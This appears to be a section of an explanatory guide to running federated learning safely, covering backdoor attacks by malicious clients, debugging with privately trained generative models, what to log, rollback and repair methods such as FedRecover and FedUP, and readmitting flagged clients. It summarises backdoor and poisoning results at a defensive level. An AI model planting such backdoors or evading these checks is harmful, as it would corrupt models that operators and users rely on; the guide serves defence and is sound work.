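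Chen and colleagues tested attacks instead of defences, using 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were malicious. Under realistic conditions, several backdoors that had looked almost uniformly successful became unstable or failed on tabular data. Others still worked well on images and text. Only three of the 14 software platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed offered a robust aggregation rule such as Krum, so most operators will have to add their own protection.

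### Finding a bug without seeing the data

The cause of an alarm may be a broken sensor or a programming mistake, not an attacker. Engineers would normally look at some of the data, but in federated learning they often can't. In *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019) tried training models that generate artificial examples for engineers to inspect instead.

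Their first experiment simulated a keyboard bug. In 10% of sentences, the software joined the first two words, so "I have" became a single unknown word. The operator would see unknown words become more common but wouldn't know why. The researchers used posts by 342,477 people on the programming website Stack Overflow and trained two models with client-level privacy:

1. A model that predicts whole words generated sentences. Its unknown words were unusually common in the first position, which showed *where* the problem was.
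2. A model that predicts single letters trained only on unknown words. Before the bug, its most likely outputs were programming terms such as "regex" and "xcode". Afterwards they included "i have", "i am" and "you can".

The spaces inside those "words" revealed the mistake. With 5,000 users in each of 2,000 rounds, the calculated privacy budget was ε = 9.22, a fairly weak guarantee.

The second experiment simulated a banking app that reads handwriting. On half of the phones, a faulty update swapped light and dark pixels. The researchers used *generative adversarial networks*, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Only the second network needs access to users' data, so training it privately also protects the first network's images.

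The engineers trained one pair of networks on phones where the handwriting reader worked well and another on phones where it worked badly. The generated characters were crude, but comparing the two groups made the inverted colours obvious.

The simulation provided no meaningful privacy, with an ε of about 10 million. It used only ten users per round and a noise multiplier of 0.01. With 1,000 users per round and a multiplier of 1, the average would contain the same amount of noise, so the images should be about as clear. For an app with 2 million users, the calculated ε would be 2.38 for the first group and 1.48 for the second. Each new debugging model uses more of the privacy budget, including one that engineers train to confirm that the repair worked.

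Augenstein and colleagues note that the method still works poorly when a bug affects very little data. Client-level privacy also makes it unsuitable for finding a fault at a single client, because the noise is meant to hide what any one client contributes.

Operators now have simpler tools for the first steps. The two-server systems based on Prio can count errors by app version or phone model without revealing who reported them. At ε = 1 and δ = 10<sup>−5</sup>, such a count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8, so it would be easy to see if a bad release made training fail on 325 of 6,500 phones. An enclave like the one Google uses for its keyboard could calculate similar statistics from the training data.

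With ten hospitals, noise of 4.8 would completely hide one or two failures. It is easier to ask the hospital, whose staff are allowed to look at their own scans. The coordinator can send the staff a small program that compares recent images with older ones, and they can report the cause without sharing images.

### What to log

Storing every upload would make it easiest to investigate an alarm later, but Romandini and colleagues warn that an intruder could use the archive to reconstruct clients' data. The archive would also be large. A keyboard model with 10 million parameters takes up about 40 MB, so saving the model after each of 3,000 rounds requires 120 GB. Saving 6,500 uploads from every round would require 780 TB.

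When the clients are phones, the coordinator usually only needs to record how many uploads each test flagged, broken down by app version and phone model. A record for each phone would add little, since most take part only a few times. When the clients are hospitals, the coordinator can keep each round's test scores, software versions and decisions, and delete the uploads once the round is over.

When clients add noise before uploading, the existing privacy guarantee also covers scores the server calculates from those uploads, because further calculation cannot undo the noise. With central noise, the server calculates scores before the noise is added, so the ε stated for the final model doesn't cover them. These scores need restricted access and a deletion date.

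### When to roll back

One suspicious upload rarely justifies rolling back to an older model, because clipping limits the upload's effect. An operator should roll back after confirming a backdoor, or if the error on clean data stays well outside the pilot's range for several evaluations. Chen and colleagues advise providers to watch for unstable results as well as falling accuracy.

The right version to restore is the last one from before the bad client joined or the fault began, which may be long before the first alarm. Training then continues without that client. Restoring the model does not recover the privacy budget used in the discarded rounds, because those rounds have already revealed information. Repeating them uses more of the budget.

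Some methods try to avoid retraining. FedRecover, for example, uses stored uploads to estimate how training would have gone without the malicious clients. In Khan and colleagues' tests on handwritten characters, an attack lowered accuracy from 82% to 66%, and FedRecover raised it to 74%. When the detector had missed 30% of malicious clients and wrongly removed 30% of honest ones, accuracy after recovery was only 67%. In one comparison, retraining from scratch reached 80% with the same number of client updates that FedRecover needed to reach 76%. Retraining from scratch also doesn't require stored uploads.

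FedUP, a repair method by Romandini and colleagues, needs uploads only from the latest round. It finds large parameters on which malicious and honest clients disagree, sets some of them to zero and trains for a few more rounds. If the detector has wrongly flagged a group of honest clients with rare data, the repair could erase what the model learned from them, so somebody should confirm the alarm first. Attackers could also disrupt training by triggering the repair repeatedly, so FedUP limits how often it can run, and an automatic rollback needs the same limit.

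### How an excluded client returns

Bhaskar and colleagues describe a simple way to restore a flagged client's influence. When the server flags a client, it sets a counter to a fixed number and gives the client's uploads less weight. The counter falls by one after each round without a flag, and the client regains its full weight when the counter reaches zero.

With a 5% false-alarm rate, this penalty would reduce an honest client's weight about 23% of the time if the counter starts at 5, and about 40% if it starts at 10. Clients with unusual data, whom the test flags more often, might never return to full weight.

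Hospitals need a person who can overrule the test. The coordinator should tell the hospital what looked wrong, let its staff check their data and equipment, and keep scoring its uploads without using them in training. If the cause is a rare patient group, the hospital should return with a threshold that fits its own data. If the cause is a broken scanner, the hospital can return after a few normal uploads. For phones, detailed explanations would help attackers learn how to pass the test, so it is safer to let suspensions expire after a fixed time.

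### Questions for a reviewer

- How many honest uploads will the check flag per round, and what share of its alarms will be right?
- Did the test use realistic client data, random selection and the same noise and encryption as the real system?
- How often does the check flag each group of honest clients when nobody attacks?
- What are the retention rates for malicious and honest uploads?
- Do the results hold over at least six seeds and against attackers who know the threshold?
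- How accurate is the model for each class and each client, with and without the check?
- Which logs contain information about individual clients, who can read them, and when will the operator delete them?
- Who decides on a rollback, and how can a wrongly excluded client return?
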